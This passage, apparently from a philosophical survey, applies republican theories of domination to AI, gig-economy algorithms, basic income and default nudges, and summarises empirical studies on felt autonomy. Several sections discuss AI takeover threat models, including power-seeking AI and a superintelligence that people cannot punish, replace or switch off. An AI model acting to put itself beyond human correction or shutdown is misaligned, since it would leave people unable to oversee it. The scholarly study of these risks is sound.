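The best reply to the case of the gentle man is that the police would arrest him if he attacked his neighbours, so his neighbours can usually ignore his strength. The same goes for the nurse if the law protects patients effectively. On this view, domination depends on what someone can do without facing serious consequences. This reply does not fully defend the theory, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pettit accepted in 1999 that even caring parents would dominate their children in a state of nature, where no law restrains them.

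For groups, Pettit distinguishes between an agent that can interfere and the possibility that such an agent will form. Students in an ordinary class could drive their professor out of the room if they all acted together, but none of them expects the others to join in. Domination is therefore only a possibility, and the professor should worry about it in proportion to how likely it is. By contrast, when a woman walks into a café full of hostile racists, and each customer knows the others would back him if he told her to get out, the group already has the power to make her leave.

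Ian Shapiro raises a different problem, using the example of a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but only ever attacks black children. It seems odd to say that the bully dominates the white children just as much. A republican can answer that the black children are also worse off in other ways, since they are the ones he hurts. Dorothea Gädeke would instead look at the social norms that give some people lower standing than others.

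These replies make Sparrow's argument stronger in one way and weaker in another. Because the gentle man's neighbours can call the police, he does not dominate them, but no police force could arrest a superintelligence. An AI that people could not punish, replace or switch off is therefore a much clearer case of domination than a strong neighbour. But an AI that might one day acquire such power has not yet made people unfree, and they should worry about it as they would about any other danger, according to how likely and how bad it is.

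### Domination or inferiority?

Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what people dislike about having a master. In his view, the problem is subordination, which means ranking as another person's inferior. One person may subordinate another by having power over her, by having more influence over third parties than she does, or by getting more respect for no good reason.

Kolodny's idea of subordination differs from Pettit's idea of domination in ways that matter for AI. A person can be dominated without knowing it, but subordination depends on people's attitudes. The stronger person has to use or welcome the power, or the weaker one has to submit to it. Subordination is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Kolodny also thinks it can exist only between individual human beings, because it makes no sense to rank a person below an organisation. People can still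 be subordinate to the officials who run an organisation, since the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people.

An AI is not a human being, so by the same reasoning it could not subordinate anyone. Residents of the city could object if a few councillors or engineers decided what the AI did and everyone else had to accept it. But if a superintelligence answered to nobody and treated everyone alike, no person would rank above any other because of it. Kolodny accepts that people may have some complaint about being under such an alien power, but finds subordination more clearly objectionable.

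Pettit answers with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, it would be enough for Torvald to feel goodwill and regret his power, even if the law stayed the same. Nora could also end her subordination by becoming indifferent or defiant, and she would be partly at fault if she didn't. Pettit thinks she needs a change in the law. He argues that people who live under a master object mainly to being at the master's mercy, and only secondarily to ranking below him.

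Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, observes that slavery is wrong for so many reasons that examples of it cannot show which theory is right. Sparrow's comparison with pets has the same problem, because a pet is both inferior to its owner and at its owner's mercy. A better test would be a power that nobody notices. Suppose the city's AI could cut off any household's electricity without giving a reason, but had never done so and had told nobody. According to Kolodny's theory, residents would not be subordinated while they were unaware of this power and nobody was using or welcoming it. Pettit's theory implies that they could discover years later that they had been unfree all along. Anyone who thinks they would have a legitimate complaint about those years has a reason to prefer Pettit's theory, at least for AI.

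### Does powerful AI mean powerless humans?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. Power over people is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. It need not be objectionable, as with an honourable basketball coach whose players agree to follow instructions. The power to do things can grow for many people at once. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich and so be able to do more, but her patients can do more as well.

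The distinction exposes a gap in a common argument about AI. Many researchers expect AI systems to seek power because money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. But this only suggests that they will seek the power to do things, and they could gain a lot of that power without taking any from humans. Bales therefore thinks we need a further argument to show that powerful AI would disempower people.

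Bales describes three ways an AI might undermine people's autonomy. The first is domination, by which Bales means illegitimate power over people. The second is incapacitation, the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves. The third is disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

Bales considers AI systems that do not care about human flourishing, which makes them less friendly than Sparrow's superintelligence. Even these systems might not control people. Weak ones would be unable to, and extremely capable ones might have little reason to, since they might not need human labour or fear human resistance. The case for expecting control is strongest in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain from their work or fear from their opposition. Even there, trading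 with people might take fewer resources and be safer than forcing them to obey.

Much also depends on the systems' goals. An AI that has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute needs few resources. One whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might take what people need to live well. Bales considers the evidence that AI will have such unlimited goals speculative.

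These arguments concern whether AI would use its power against people. Bales agrees with Sparrow that AI systems could plausibly dominate people without ever using that power against them, once the systems ran armies and economies and people could no longer put pressure on them. Even that is not certain, because some AI systems might set up institutions that prevented other systems from controlling humans. But people would then depend on the systems that protected them, and a republican would want to know who controlled those systems.

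In Bales's terms, a friendly superintelligence would dominate people if they could not stop it, even if it cured diseases, made everyone richer and gave them far more control over their daily lives than they have now. With those benefits, people's power would increase enormously by Heitzig and Potham's measure. The superintelligence might also disenfranchise them. Bales imagines humans flourishing on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The humans could still run their own affairs, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

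This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to control anyone. Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that people who change the physical world, for example by planting trees or poisoning forests, usually also change the conditions in which others live, sometimes for generations. The city's AI does this whenever it rebuilds a street. If it made all such decisions, residents could have excellent transport and clean air but no influence over what kind of city they lived in.

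### Who would be the master?

This section has so far treated the AI as the dominator, but republicans hold that only an agent can dominate. Pettit says that a system is an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by how it represents its surroundings. This definition covers a town council, and it seems to cover an AI that monitors traffic and changes its plans to keep the air clean.

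Sparks and Jayaram (2022) disagree in *Rule by Automation*. They argue that automated systems cannot dominate anyone because they have no will or intentions, and that governments could therefore increase freedom by using them to replace officials' discretion. For example, a vague standard such as "reasonable suspicion" gives a police officer a good deal of freedom to decide whom to search. A machine that applied a fixed rule would have no moods, and people would not need to show it deference. The argument may hold for a red-light camera, which is one of the systems they have in mind, but it is harder to accept for an AI that devises its own plans, because such an AI has discretion of its own.

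A machine without a will of its own can also carry out someone else's will. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's lending algorithm would simply transmit its creators' will if the public had no influence over it, customers could not contest its decisions, and it used criteria that not everyone could accept. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly argues that if the values built into an AI coerce its users, whoever chose those values is the main coercer. For example, an AI might refuse a user's request to put gendered language in an email because someone else has decided that it shouldn't.

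Making an AI obedient could therefore just change who dominates. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people who controlled a sufficiently powerful AI could take control of everyone else if they chose to. Suppose the city's AI follows every instruction from the council's leader. If residents cannot vote the leader out or challenge the instructions, the leader dominates them through the AI. If the AI can ignore the leader and nobody can stop it, it dominates the leader too. But if the AI nearly always gets its way because the council agrees with it, the councillors still hold the power as long as they could overrule it and know that they could.

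Pettit also requires dominators to be aware of their power. Someone who does not know he has the means to interfere cannot use them, so he does not really have the power to interfere. It is unclear what this awareness involves for an AI. If the AI only needs to represent what it could do and use this in its planning, a system that can list ways of raising a household's costs is aware of its power. If awareness requires conscious experience, it may be impossible to tell whether an AI has it.

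The requirement has the strange consequence that people in charge do not dominate anyone through a power they don't know they have. Suppose the city's software lets the council cut off any household's electricity, but no councillor knows this. On Pettit's account, the council would start to dominate residents through this function only once the councillors learned of it. Kolodny objects that such a power is likely to come to light. Pettit agrees, but replies that until it does, domination is only a likely possibility. If the AI is not an agent either, then nobody dominates the residents through the software until the councillors find out.

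## The view that social structures can dominate or free people

In Pettit's theory, people are dominated only if some agent could knowingly use a power over them. Some republicans think this overlooks much of what makes people unfree, because institutions, norms and markets can dominate people who have no particular master. If they are right, an AI could make people much freer by changing those structures, even people whom no employer, official or neighbour had ever mistreated.

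### Refusing any one boss, but not all of them

In the nineteenth-century United States, labour republicans argued that wage workers were unfree even though they could quit any job. A few people owned the land, tools and materials, so a worker, as one writer quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put it, "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master".

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch has revived their argument. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) takes three kinds of domination from his account. First, workers have to work for some employer, though not for any particular one, which Gourevitch calls structural domination. Second, employers can dictate the contract because workers need a job more than any employer needs them. Third, once at work, they are under a boss who assigns tasks, judges performance and decides whom to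 reward or fire.

Suppose a warehouse worker needs $1,400 a month for rent and food, and has no savings. Ten employers in her city would hire her at $1,800 a month, and all ten expect unpaid work on Sundays. She can turn down any one of them, but if she turns down all ten, she can't pay her rent. Before she signs a contract, no employer can interfere with her, so on Pettit's account nobody dominates her yet.

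Gourevitch would say she is forced to sell her labour because she has no reasonable alternative. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, makes this more precise with a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. An alternative is unacceptable if it is worse than the option in question and particularly bad in itself. A similar job at $1,790 would be slightly worse than one at $1,800 but not particularly bad, so it would be acceptable. Having no income is unacceptable. Bryan admits the test is imprecise, since it is hard to say how much bullying or harassment makes a job particularly bad.

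Pettit and another leading republican, Frank Lovett, think competition can protect workers. If one employer demands unpaid Sundays, the worker can move to one that doesn't, so no employer can impose its will on her. Robert Taylor would strengthen this protection with antimonopoly policies and grants of capital that help people afford to leave. Competition helps most when employers differ, but in the example all ten make the same demand, which they could do without conspiring.

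A bad job offer is also hard to criticise using Pettit's theory. Icardi (2025) points out in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* that such an offer gives an unemployed person an extra option, which she can refuse, so it does not count as interference. Yet the employer seems to be taking advantage of her. A structural account can explain the injustice by looking at why she already had no better options before the employer approached her.

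### Markets that nobody controls

William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as holding that market forces dominate people, including employers, in much the way a master does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the comparison is that a producer, like a slave, cannot act on her own judgement of what is worth doing. Competitors will drive her out of business unless she makes whatever is most profitable.

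Suppose a baker wants to pay her staff for Sundays. If her rivals don't and sell bread more cheaply, she may have to copy them or close. She cannot negotiate with the market as she could with a landlord. She can compete by selling better or cheaper bread, but this only puts the same pressure on other bakers.

Pettit, Lovett and Roberts could all agree that nobody sets the price of bread. For Pettit and Lovett, this is good because the baker doesn't depend on any particular person's will. On Roberts's reading of Marx, it is part of the problem, because the baker has nobody she could persuade to change the price.

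The weather also limits people and does not respond to their complaints, but it dominates them only metaphorically. People made the rules of markets, however, and could change them, so the baker may have a complaint against her society, for instance that it allows unpaid Sundays at all. That complaint alone does not show that the market dominates her, because even fair rules would put some bakers out of business.

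### Does a mugger dominate?

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) approaches social structures through a puzzle in Pettit's theory of domination. A mugger in a park points a gun at a passer-by. Pettit thinks this is domination, but it is unclear whom the mugger dominates. If the capacity to interfere is enough, he dominates everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is aiming at, then domination requires actual interference, and Pettit's theory loses its distinctive claim that people can be dominated without it. Pettit's awareness requirement rules out people the mugger hasn't seen, but Gädeke thinks the dilemma remains for everyone else.

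Gädeke responds that domination requires a robust capacity to interfere, which laws, norms or common practices support. In a society of equals, a mugger has only an opportunistic capacity. He can rob someone while nobody is around, but he has to run if the police arrive. In a sexist society that tolerates men robbing women, he could rob a woman in front of witnesses and get away with it. There he dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, although he could shoot either.

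The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports this. A man who has just escaped from slavery mugs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he could kill the slaveholder, but it would be strange to call him the dominator when the law still treats him as property.

Gädeke uses the term "interpersonal domination" for one person's robust power over another. It always involves third parties, whom she calls peripheral agents. When a man mistreats a woman, for example, these may be police officers who ignore her complaint or neighbours who blame her. They do not dominate her themselves, but the man could not count on getting away with it if they behaved differently.

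Systemic domination can exist without a particular dominator. Gädeke imagines a woman in a sexist society who works at a helpdesk for women, lives in a women's community and has no relationships with men. No man is in a position to interfere with her, so Pettit would say she is only at risk of domination. Gädeke thinks she is already dominated, because she lives under norms that define her sexuality and give her no say in them. Icardi applies the idea to unemployed people, who have a low position in the labour market even before they meet an employer. The same idea would also apply to the warehouse worker before she signs a contract.

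Gädeke accepts an odd consequence of this account, that the victim of an ordinary mugging is not dominated, even with a gun to her head. The mugger threatens her life and restricts her choices, but if the police and courts take her side, she keeps her status as a free person. Gädeke thinks a theory that treated all muggings alike would make racism and sexism look like the misbehaviour of a few individuals.

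Gädeke's theory is about power between humans. She says nobody could acquire robust power over others unless other people at least tacitly allowed it, and she sets aside the possibility of a deity or alien powerful enough not to need their support. Sparrow's friendly superintelligence would be such a being. The city's AI is not, because the council funds it, engineers maintain it and courts enforce its charges. These people are peripheral agents, and they could stop cooperating. If the AI took over their work, its power would depend less on human norms, and Gädeke's account would explain it less well.

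### Do institutions dominate, or only help people to?

Hasan (2021) argues in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* that domination by institutions is the basic kind. On this view, the institution of slavery dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker. Gädeke accepts that individuals can dominate one another with the support of social norms, but Hasan denies that individuals as such ever dominate.

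Republican theorists usually reply that only agents can dominate people, though institutions can enable them to do it. Slave law gives a slaveholder his power, but the slaveholder is the one who can use it. In Lovett's example, a few slaveholders on an island repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may still be poor and malnourished, but Lovett thinks nobody dominates them any more.

Lovett's verdict is less convincing if the islanders remain slaves in law, so that any visitor could claim them as property and the neighbouring islands would enforce the claim. Pettit could say that they face a serious risk of domination, while Hasan could say that the law of slavery already dominates them and that they would be right to complain about it before a ship appeared.

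Hasan also objects that the standard reply makes a slaveholder too much like a bandit in an alley. On that reply, each has an unchecked power to interfere, and it makes no essential difference whether the power comes from the law or a gun. Its defenders can answer that slavery is much worse because it lasts longer, covers more of a person's life and leaves her nobody to appeal to. This explains most of the difference without saying that laws dominate.

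Both sides would abolish slavery, but their dispute matters more when replacing the person in power would leave people's situation unchanged. If the warehouse worker's boss retires and a friendlier one replaces him, she still has the same ten employers to choose from. Pettit's approach focuses on whoever has power over her, while Hasan's focuses on the rules that would give anyone in the same position that power.

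### Algorithms as managers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algorithms in some workplaces assign tasks, cut the paid hours of people who work too slowly, and even dismiss them. Muldoon and Raekstad study a similar arrangement in ride-hailing and food delivery. They define algorithmic domination as being under a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. "Directly" means that the algorithm can send instructions without a human interpreting them or making the decision.

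They use other researchers' studies of companies such as Uber and Deliveroo to examine three powers that managers traditionally have. One is control of information. In a 2016 study of Uber drivers by Rosenblat and Stark, the app showed drivers the passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they couldn't tell whether a trip would be too short to be worthwhile or would end somewhere inconvenient.

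Companies also have the power to decide who does what. They can change pay from minute to minute and adjust offers to a particular worker's behaviour, which influences when people log on and which jobs they accept. Workers have to guess whether a better offer will come and whether refusing this one will affect what they see next. A Deliveroo rider said that riders had to "follow instructions to the letter" because they depended completely on the app.

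Companies also use algorithms to assess people. Lee and colleagues found in 2015 that drivers with average ratings below 4.7 out of 5 feared losing their work. Muldoon and Raekstad report that algorithms have deleted workers' accounts without warning, and that the workers had no right to contest the decision.

This is good evidence that such software can give companies more ways to interfere with workers, but weaker evidence that gig workers are less free overall than people in comparable jobs. Workers in the same studies liked choosing when to work, which a restaurant dishwasher usually cannot do. Many of the findings come from interviews at a few companies several years ago, so they may not describe how those apps work now.

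Muldoon and Raekstad conclude that the bosses, meaning a company's owners and managers acting as a group, dominate the workers, and that the algorithm is the bosses' tool. They also discuss a fictitious legislator who leaves automatic machines to run an oppressive regime, then dies. They count this as algorithmic domination, but leave open whether domination requires an agent who dominates. In a workplace, they would hold the bosses responsible even if the software ran without human help, because the bosses chose to introduce it and keep it running.

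If ownership is the problem, workers who owned similar software could use it without being dominated. CoopCycle, a European federation of worker-owned delivery firms, has software that matches couriers with orders and calculates routes. Members can decide together what delivery time is reasonable and what the app should optimize. Christiaens (2024) also defends worker-owned platforms, but warns that they face serious challenges.

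One such challenge comes from Rosa Luxemburg, who thought that cooperatives in a capitalist economy would have to behave like capitalist firms or dissolve. If a rival delivered meals faster by pushing its couriers harder, CoopCycle's members might vote to push themselves harder too. They would have no boss, but they would be in the same position as the baker on Roberts's reading of Marx. Muldoon and Raekstad accept that competition is a serious difficulty, although some large cooperatives have survived it.

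### Platforms and public services

Dependence on a company can also arise without employment. Bryan gives the example of software developers who need Apple's and Google's app stores to reach customers. The two companies set the terms and influence which apps people see. A developer with her own money and no boss can still be unable to make a living without their cooperation. Whole communities can also be in this position. In 2017, without any order from Amazon, 238 American cities competed for its second headquarters with offers that included tax breaks and renamed streets.

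Republicans often try to protect people by making it easy to leave. This works badly on platforms, because each person who joins makes a platform more useful to the others, so the others lose more by leaving. Someone who quits the only app her friends use loses touch with them, even if deleting the account is easy.

The political theorist Michael Thompson adds that power can work through habit. He uses "constitutive domination" to mean a power to shape norms and values so that people come to accept an arrangement that serves those at the top. A person who has clicked "accept" on thousands of privacy notices may stop thinking of it as a choice. This explanation is hard to test, because people can also accept an arrangement after considering it and finding that they like it. But it is consistent with Pettit's view, since a company can dominate its users while habit and dependence discourage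 them from objecting.

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that AI systems have arbitrary power over people's basic liberties when they are used in hospitals, banks, courts and public administration, which few people can avoid. For example, a patient who doesn't get the treatment she needs may be unable to work. Explaining its decisions would not be enough to make such a system accountable. Maas compares a system that only explains itself to a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them, but doesn't have to take their interests into account.

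Maas finds the root cause in the law and wider social structures, which leave most decisions to those who develop and deploy AI. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation on the same subject, more plainly identifies developers as the dominators. It traces their power to how decision-making is distributed, AI's technical limitations and structures that favour developers over users.

Maas's argument is strongest where an AI in effect makes the final decision. A hospital system that only advises a doctor, who often overrules it, has much less power over patients. Suppose, then, that the city's AI wrongly refuses a resident housing benefit, and that she has no right of appeal. The theories could be applied to her case as follows:

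| View | Who or what dominates her | What would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit | The council, or the AI if it is an agent aware of its power | People would need control over that agent |
| Muldoon and Raekstad | Those who introduced the AI and keep it running | They would have to share control of the system |
| Maas | The AI, together with its developers and deployers | The law would have to give the public a say in their decisions |
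| Gädeke | Anyone with a robust power over her, and the norms that give claimants a low status | Claimants would need equal standing |
| Hasan | The law on benefits | The law itself |

Suppose the council replaced the AI with human clerks but still allowed no appeals. This would make no essential difference on Hasan's view, and perhaps little on Gädeke's. On Pettit's view, it would matter how much discretion the clerks had. If they had to apply strict rules, the council would still be the dominator. If they could decide as they liked, they would dominate the resident too.

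### Changing structures to free people

If social structures can make people unfree, better ones should be able to free them. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a model of how AI might help. The model builds on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

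In the model, a person has resources x and personal characteristics c, and lives in social conditions s. If f is a way of using her resources, the result is b = f(x; s, c), where b is the list of things she does and ways she lives. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all results she could choose.

In London and Heidari's example, a villager who reads well may still be unable to borrow books if the nearest library is in a city and there are no buses. Money for books would change x, reading lessons would change c, and a bus route would change s, the separate variable for social conditions that London and Heidari add to Sen's version. This addition makes their model suitable for an AI that changes people's circumstances without trying to persuade them.

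Extra options are not always valuable. A voice-controlled speaker lets someone play music without picking up her phone, which for most people is a trivial benefit. London and Heidari call a benefit meaningful if it improves a person's basic capabilities, such as health or control over her environment, or helps her pursue the life she would value on reflection.

They also set two conditions for any intervention. It must not take away a person's last chance to live above a minimum level in every basic capability. And for each of the lives open to her that are best by her own values, it must leave her one at least as good. The second condition protects someone like Wall's family farmer, who might meet the basic minimum in another job but have no life left that he valued as much.

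But the second condition is very demanding. Almost any large reform takes away a way of life that somebody values, and rules that helped the warehouse worker might ruin a small employer who loved his business. London and Heidari limit the freedom to follow a life plan to plans that don't restrict other people's basic entitlements. That limit would let a reformer override an employer who could survive only by keeping workers below the minimum, but it wouldn't settle conflicts among people who all had enough.

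### An income that an AI can withdraw

Suppose the city's AI runs the energy system so profitably that it can pay every adult $1,500 a month. The warehouse worker needs $1,400, so she can now live without a job. By Cohen's test, she has a reasonable alternative, so nothing forces her to work for any of the ten employers. In London and Heidari's model, the payment increases her resources, so she can choose lives she could not afford before.

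She may still want the job, since it would more than double her income. But she and her colleagues can afford to refuse unpaid Sundays, so employers will probably have to pay for Sunday work. The AI has reduced structural domination by changing what happens to the worker if she says no, without ordering employers to do anything or trying to change her mind.

Bryan thinks a basic income would not entirely end structural domination. If the worker used the money to start a bakery, she might still depend on a bank, a delivery platform or a few rich customers. Bryan would ask how much she needed their cooperation to make a living, and whether she could make them consider her interests. Cohen similarly described garment workers who owned their sewing machines but could use them only when working for an employer.

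Now suppose the AI can stop paying anyone at will, although it is kind and has never done so. If the worker has left her job and spends all she receives, she could not pay her rent the month the payments stopped. She might hesitate to join a protest against the AI's street closures. She could once have earned a living from any of ten employers, but now she depends on this AI. On Pettit's account, either the AI or whoever controls it dominates her.

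If the payments end, the worker may be unable to go back to her old situation. She has lost her place at the warehouse, and if thousands of others left at the same time, the employers may have automated the work. This is a reply to someone who might object that ending payments she has no right to only returns her to where she was, and so doesn't interfere with her. The objection could draw on Kolodny's interpretation of interference, quoted by Icardi, that to interfere with someone is to leave her choices worse than she is entitled to from the interferer.

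London and Heidari say that relying on an AI for something essential creates a high-stakes situation, even where there was none before. They also describe how someone can use such dependence to coerce. In their example, an older person accepts unwanted surveillance because the relative who wants it might otherwise withdraw help.

However, their measure of freedom does not capture the problem by itself. While the payments continue, the worker can do the same things whether she receives the $1,500 by right or as a favour, so Q is the same. The difference is in which options she would keep if the AI changed its mind. London and Heidari treat domination as a separate wrong, but they describe the dominator as using its power to make someone serve its own goals, so an AI that never used its power this way might not count as dominating anyone.

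The AI has also not fully removed the structural domination, because the ten employers still offer the same bad terms to anyone without an income. The worker therefore has much to fear from losing the payments, which gives the AI more power over her. If the AI had also changed the labour market so that decent jobs were easy to find, losing the payments would be only a setback, and the AI would have less power over her.

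### When is the exchange a gain?

Whether a worker gains by exchanging her employer's power over her for an AI's depends partly on how much of her life each power covers. An employer mainly controls her working day, and she can go home or change jobs. An AI that pays her could make the payments depend on where she lived, whom she met or what she said in public. If it also set her rent and energy tariff, losing its favour would be worse than losing any job. The exchange looks better if the AI has to pay everyone the same amount, because it then can't threaten to cut her payments alone.

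One could also compare how likely each power is to harm her. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the AI will end the payments, the chance that it does so within thirty years is about 26 per cent. Without the payments, she would almost certainly spend those thirty years working for employers whose terms she could not refuse. Someone who measured freedom by the likelihood of interference would take the income.

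Pettit's followers would reply that a low risk of interference does not make her free. But they don't have to advise her to refuse the money, because domination comes in degrees and other things matter besides freedom. They could agree that the payments greatly improve her life and still object to the terms on which she receives them.

Her ability to manage without the AI also matters. If she lives on the payments alone, she can save $100 a month and would need seven years to save six months' expenses. A part-time job paying $700 a month would reduce that to less than a year and let her keep her skills and contacts. The exchange is therefore safer for people who use the income to bargain for better work than for those who stop working.

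Some residents would benefit even more clearly. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she has no money of her own already lives under interpersonal domination. So does a disabled man whose support depends on the mood of one official. An equal payment to everyone could free them both from the person who has power over them now, though the AI would still have a more distant power over them.

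The AI could instead provide the income by giving the worker $450,000 once, as her own property. At an annual return of 4 per cent, that sum would pay $1,500 a month indefinitely. The AI could not then ruin her just by stopping a payment. It would have to take the money back, and a court could prevent that. A legal right to monthly payments would protect her similarly if a court could enforce it against the AI. Either arrangement could reduce structural domination without giving her a new master, as long as the AI did not also control the courts.

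## How people experience changed defaults

Philosophers have mostly argued about how steering affects people's autonomy without asking the people being steered. Psychologists have begun to ask them, mainly about defaults, and the answers depend heavily on whether researchers describe a default to people or have them choose with one in place.

### Imagining a default

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, compared how autonomous people expect to feel when nudged with how autonomous they feel when it actually happens. In 2020 they had studied only expectations. They asked 455 people online to imagine moving into a flat and picking from a list of 14 green amenities, each of which would add a few dollars to the monthly rent. One group saw a list with every box already ticked, another saw a plea to think of the environment,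 and a third saw a plain list. After reading an explanation of the technique, participants rated how autonomous they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5.

People who imagined the ticked boxes gave an average rating of 3.36, against 3.89 in each of the other groups. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, which by psychologists' usual convention is between a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). The plea made people feel more pressure than the plain list did, but they didn't expect it to reduce their autonomy.

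A second study, with 601 people, more closely resembled the city's green tariff. Participants imagined choosing between conventional electricity and a more expensive mix that was half green. Expected autonomy was 3.31 when the form had the green mix already selected, 3.72 when it had nothing selected, and 3.88 when it mentioned that most tenants had picked the green mix. People seemed to mind the preselection in particular, rather than every attempt to influence them.

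Part of the reason may be that the researchers told them people are usually unaware of nudges. In a third study, with 750 people, expected autonomy under the default averaged 3.22 when the explanation included this remark and 3.48 when it didn't, compared with 3.65 among people who saw no nudge. Only the group given the remark scored reliably lower than the group that saw no nudge. But the difference between 3.22 and 3.48 could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the remark lowered expected autonomy.

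### Choosing under one

The 2021 follow-up used a choice that people could really make, asking participants in a five-minute online study whether they would do a version twice as long for no extra pay. When 451 people only imagined being asked, those who saw a ticked box expected to feel slightly less autonomous, though again this could be chance. When another 454 people answered for real, 45 per cent of those with a blank form chose the longer version, compared with 61 per cent of those with the longer version already ticked. The two groups felt equally autonomous.

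A third experiment, with 1,322 people, included both imagined and real choices. Among people who imagined the choice, expected autonomy was 3.90 without a default, 3.78 with one, and 3.69 with a default and an explanation of how it worked. Only the default with an explanation was reliably lower than no default, by 0.31 standard deviations. Among people who made a real choice, neither the default nor the explanation made a difference.

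However, the default had little effect this time, raising the share of people who chose the longer version from 43 to 49 per cent, which could be chance. With so few people swayed, we can't learn much from the experiment about how being swayed feels. Wachner and colleagues therefore also ran a separate analysis of the people who remembered how the question had appeared. In that group the default did work, at least when it came without an explanation, and people still felt no less autonomous.

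Some researchers suggest that people overestimate how much a nudge will bother them, just as they overestimate the emotional impact of many other events. Five minutes may also be too little to bother anyone.

*Experiencing default nudges* (Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström, 2024) used slightly higher stakes and included active choice in three experiments with 2,083 participants in total. In the first two, people furnished an imaginary flat with ten appliances, and each green version cost an extra $1 to $7 a month. In the third, people received a real 20-cent bonus on top of a 50-cent fee and could keep the bonus or give it to hurricane relief. Under the opt-out rule, the default was the green appliance in the first two experiments and the donation in the third.

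| | Opt-out | Active choice | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: green appliances chosen | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| First experiment: autonomy (1 to 9) | 7.88 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| Second experiment: green appliances chosen | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
| Second experiment: autonomy (1 to 9) | 7.84 | 7.72 | 7.49 |
| Third experiment: gave the bonus away | 44.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| Third experiment: autonomy (1 to 9) | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.90 |

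The defaults changed what people chose but hardly affected how autonomous they felt. In the second experiment, people under the opt-out rule felt slightly more autonomous than people under the opt-in rule, perhaps because most of them wanted to be green and the default made it easy. Combining all three experiments, Michaelsen and colleagues estimated that people felt 0.035 standard deviations more autonomous under opt-out than under active choice, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.14, so a large drop in average felt autonomy is very unlikely.

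When real money was at stake, people did notice the pressure. Their ratings of how far the form threatened their freedom of choice averaged 2.95 out of 9 under opt-out and 2.55 under active choice. But the two groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they objected to the form. It seems they could tell someone was trying to influence them and, on average, didn't mind.

In the second and third experiments, half the participants also read beforehand that the format tends to influence people, and in which direction. This made no difference to felt autonomy in the second experiment, but in the third it lowered the average from 7.99 to 7.84, mostly among people who made an active choice and had no default.

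The first experiment has a flaw that matters for the city. The researchers excluded anyone who could not say afterwards how the form had worked, and people under the opt-out rule failed this check more often. That left 60 people in the opt-out group and 115 in each of the others. The excluded people were probably the least attentive, and defaults tend to affect such people most. But the third experiment, which did not exclude people for this reason, also found no drop in autonomy.

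### People who leave the default in place

A smaller study did find a drop. Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2019), in *Are defaults supportive of autonomy?*, asked 139 psychology students in Crete to choose a health insurance plan from an imaginary European Union scheme. Some students chose from three plans and others from nine. Half of all the students saw a tick beside a plan that the EU had supposedly preselected.

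The students then rated statements such as "I feel the selection I made is a product of my own thoughts" from 1 to 7. When there were three plans, the average rating was 5.06 with a default and 6.16 without one, a difference of nearly a full standard deviation. When there were nine plans, there was no difference. Arvanitis and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people may welcome a default when there is too much to compare.

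Only about 35 students saw each version of the form, so this result needs repeating. The default also affected just one of the study's three measures of experienced autonomy. Students under the default did not report having less choice or acting less willingly. Still, the measure that differed was about where a choice came from, and people can feel free and in control while suspecting that the idea was somebody else's.

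Among students who had a default, those who kept it averaged 4.83 and those who rejected it averaged 5.88. A similar pattern appears in a much more serious case, the Netherlands' 2020 change to its organ donation rules. The government wrote to every citizen who had not recorded a choice, and wrote again if they did not reply within six weeks. After another six weeks without a reply, it registered them as having no objection to donation. The letters went out province by province, so by the spring of 2021 some people had been through the whole process and others had not yet received a letter.

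Wachner, Adriaanse and colleagues asked nearly 1,200 people to rate nine statements about their autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 (*Does default organ donation registration compromise autonomous choice?*, 2022).

| Situation | Average autonomy |
|---|---|
| Registered a choice before the new law | 4.20 |
| Had not yet received a letter | 3.62 |
| Received a letter and registered a choice | 3.95 |
| Received a letter and did not respond | 3.28 |

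Of the 163 people who had received a letter, 111 registered a choice and 52 did not. Those who registered a choice felt more autonomous than people still waiting for a letter, and those who didn't felt less autonomous, by about half a standard deviation in each case. The average for the two groups combined would be about 3.74, slightly higher than that of people still waiting. As the researchers point out, anyone who looked only at the combined figure would conclude that the new default had no effect on autonomy.

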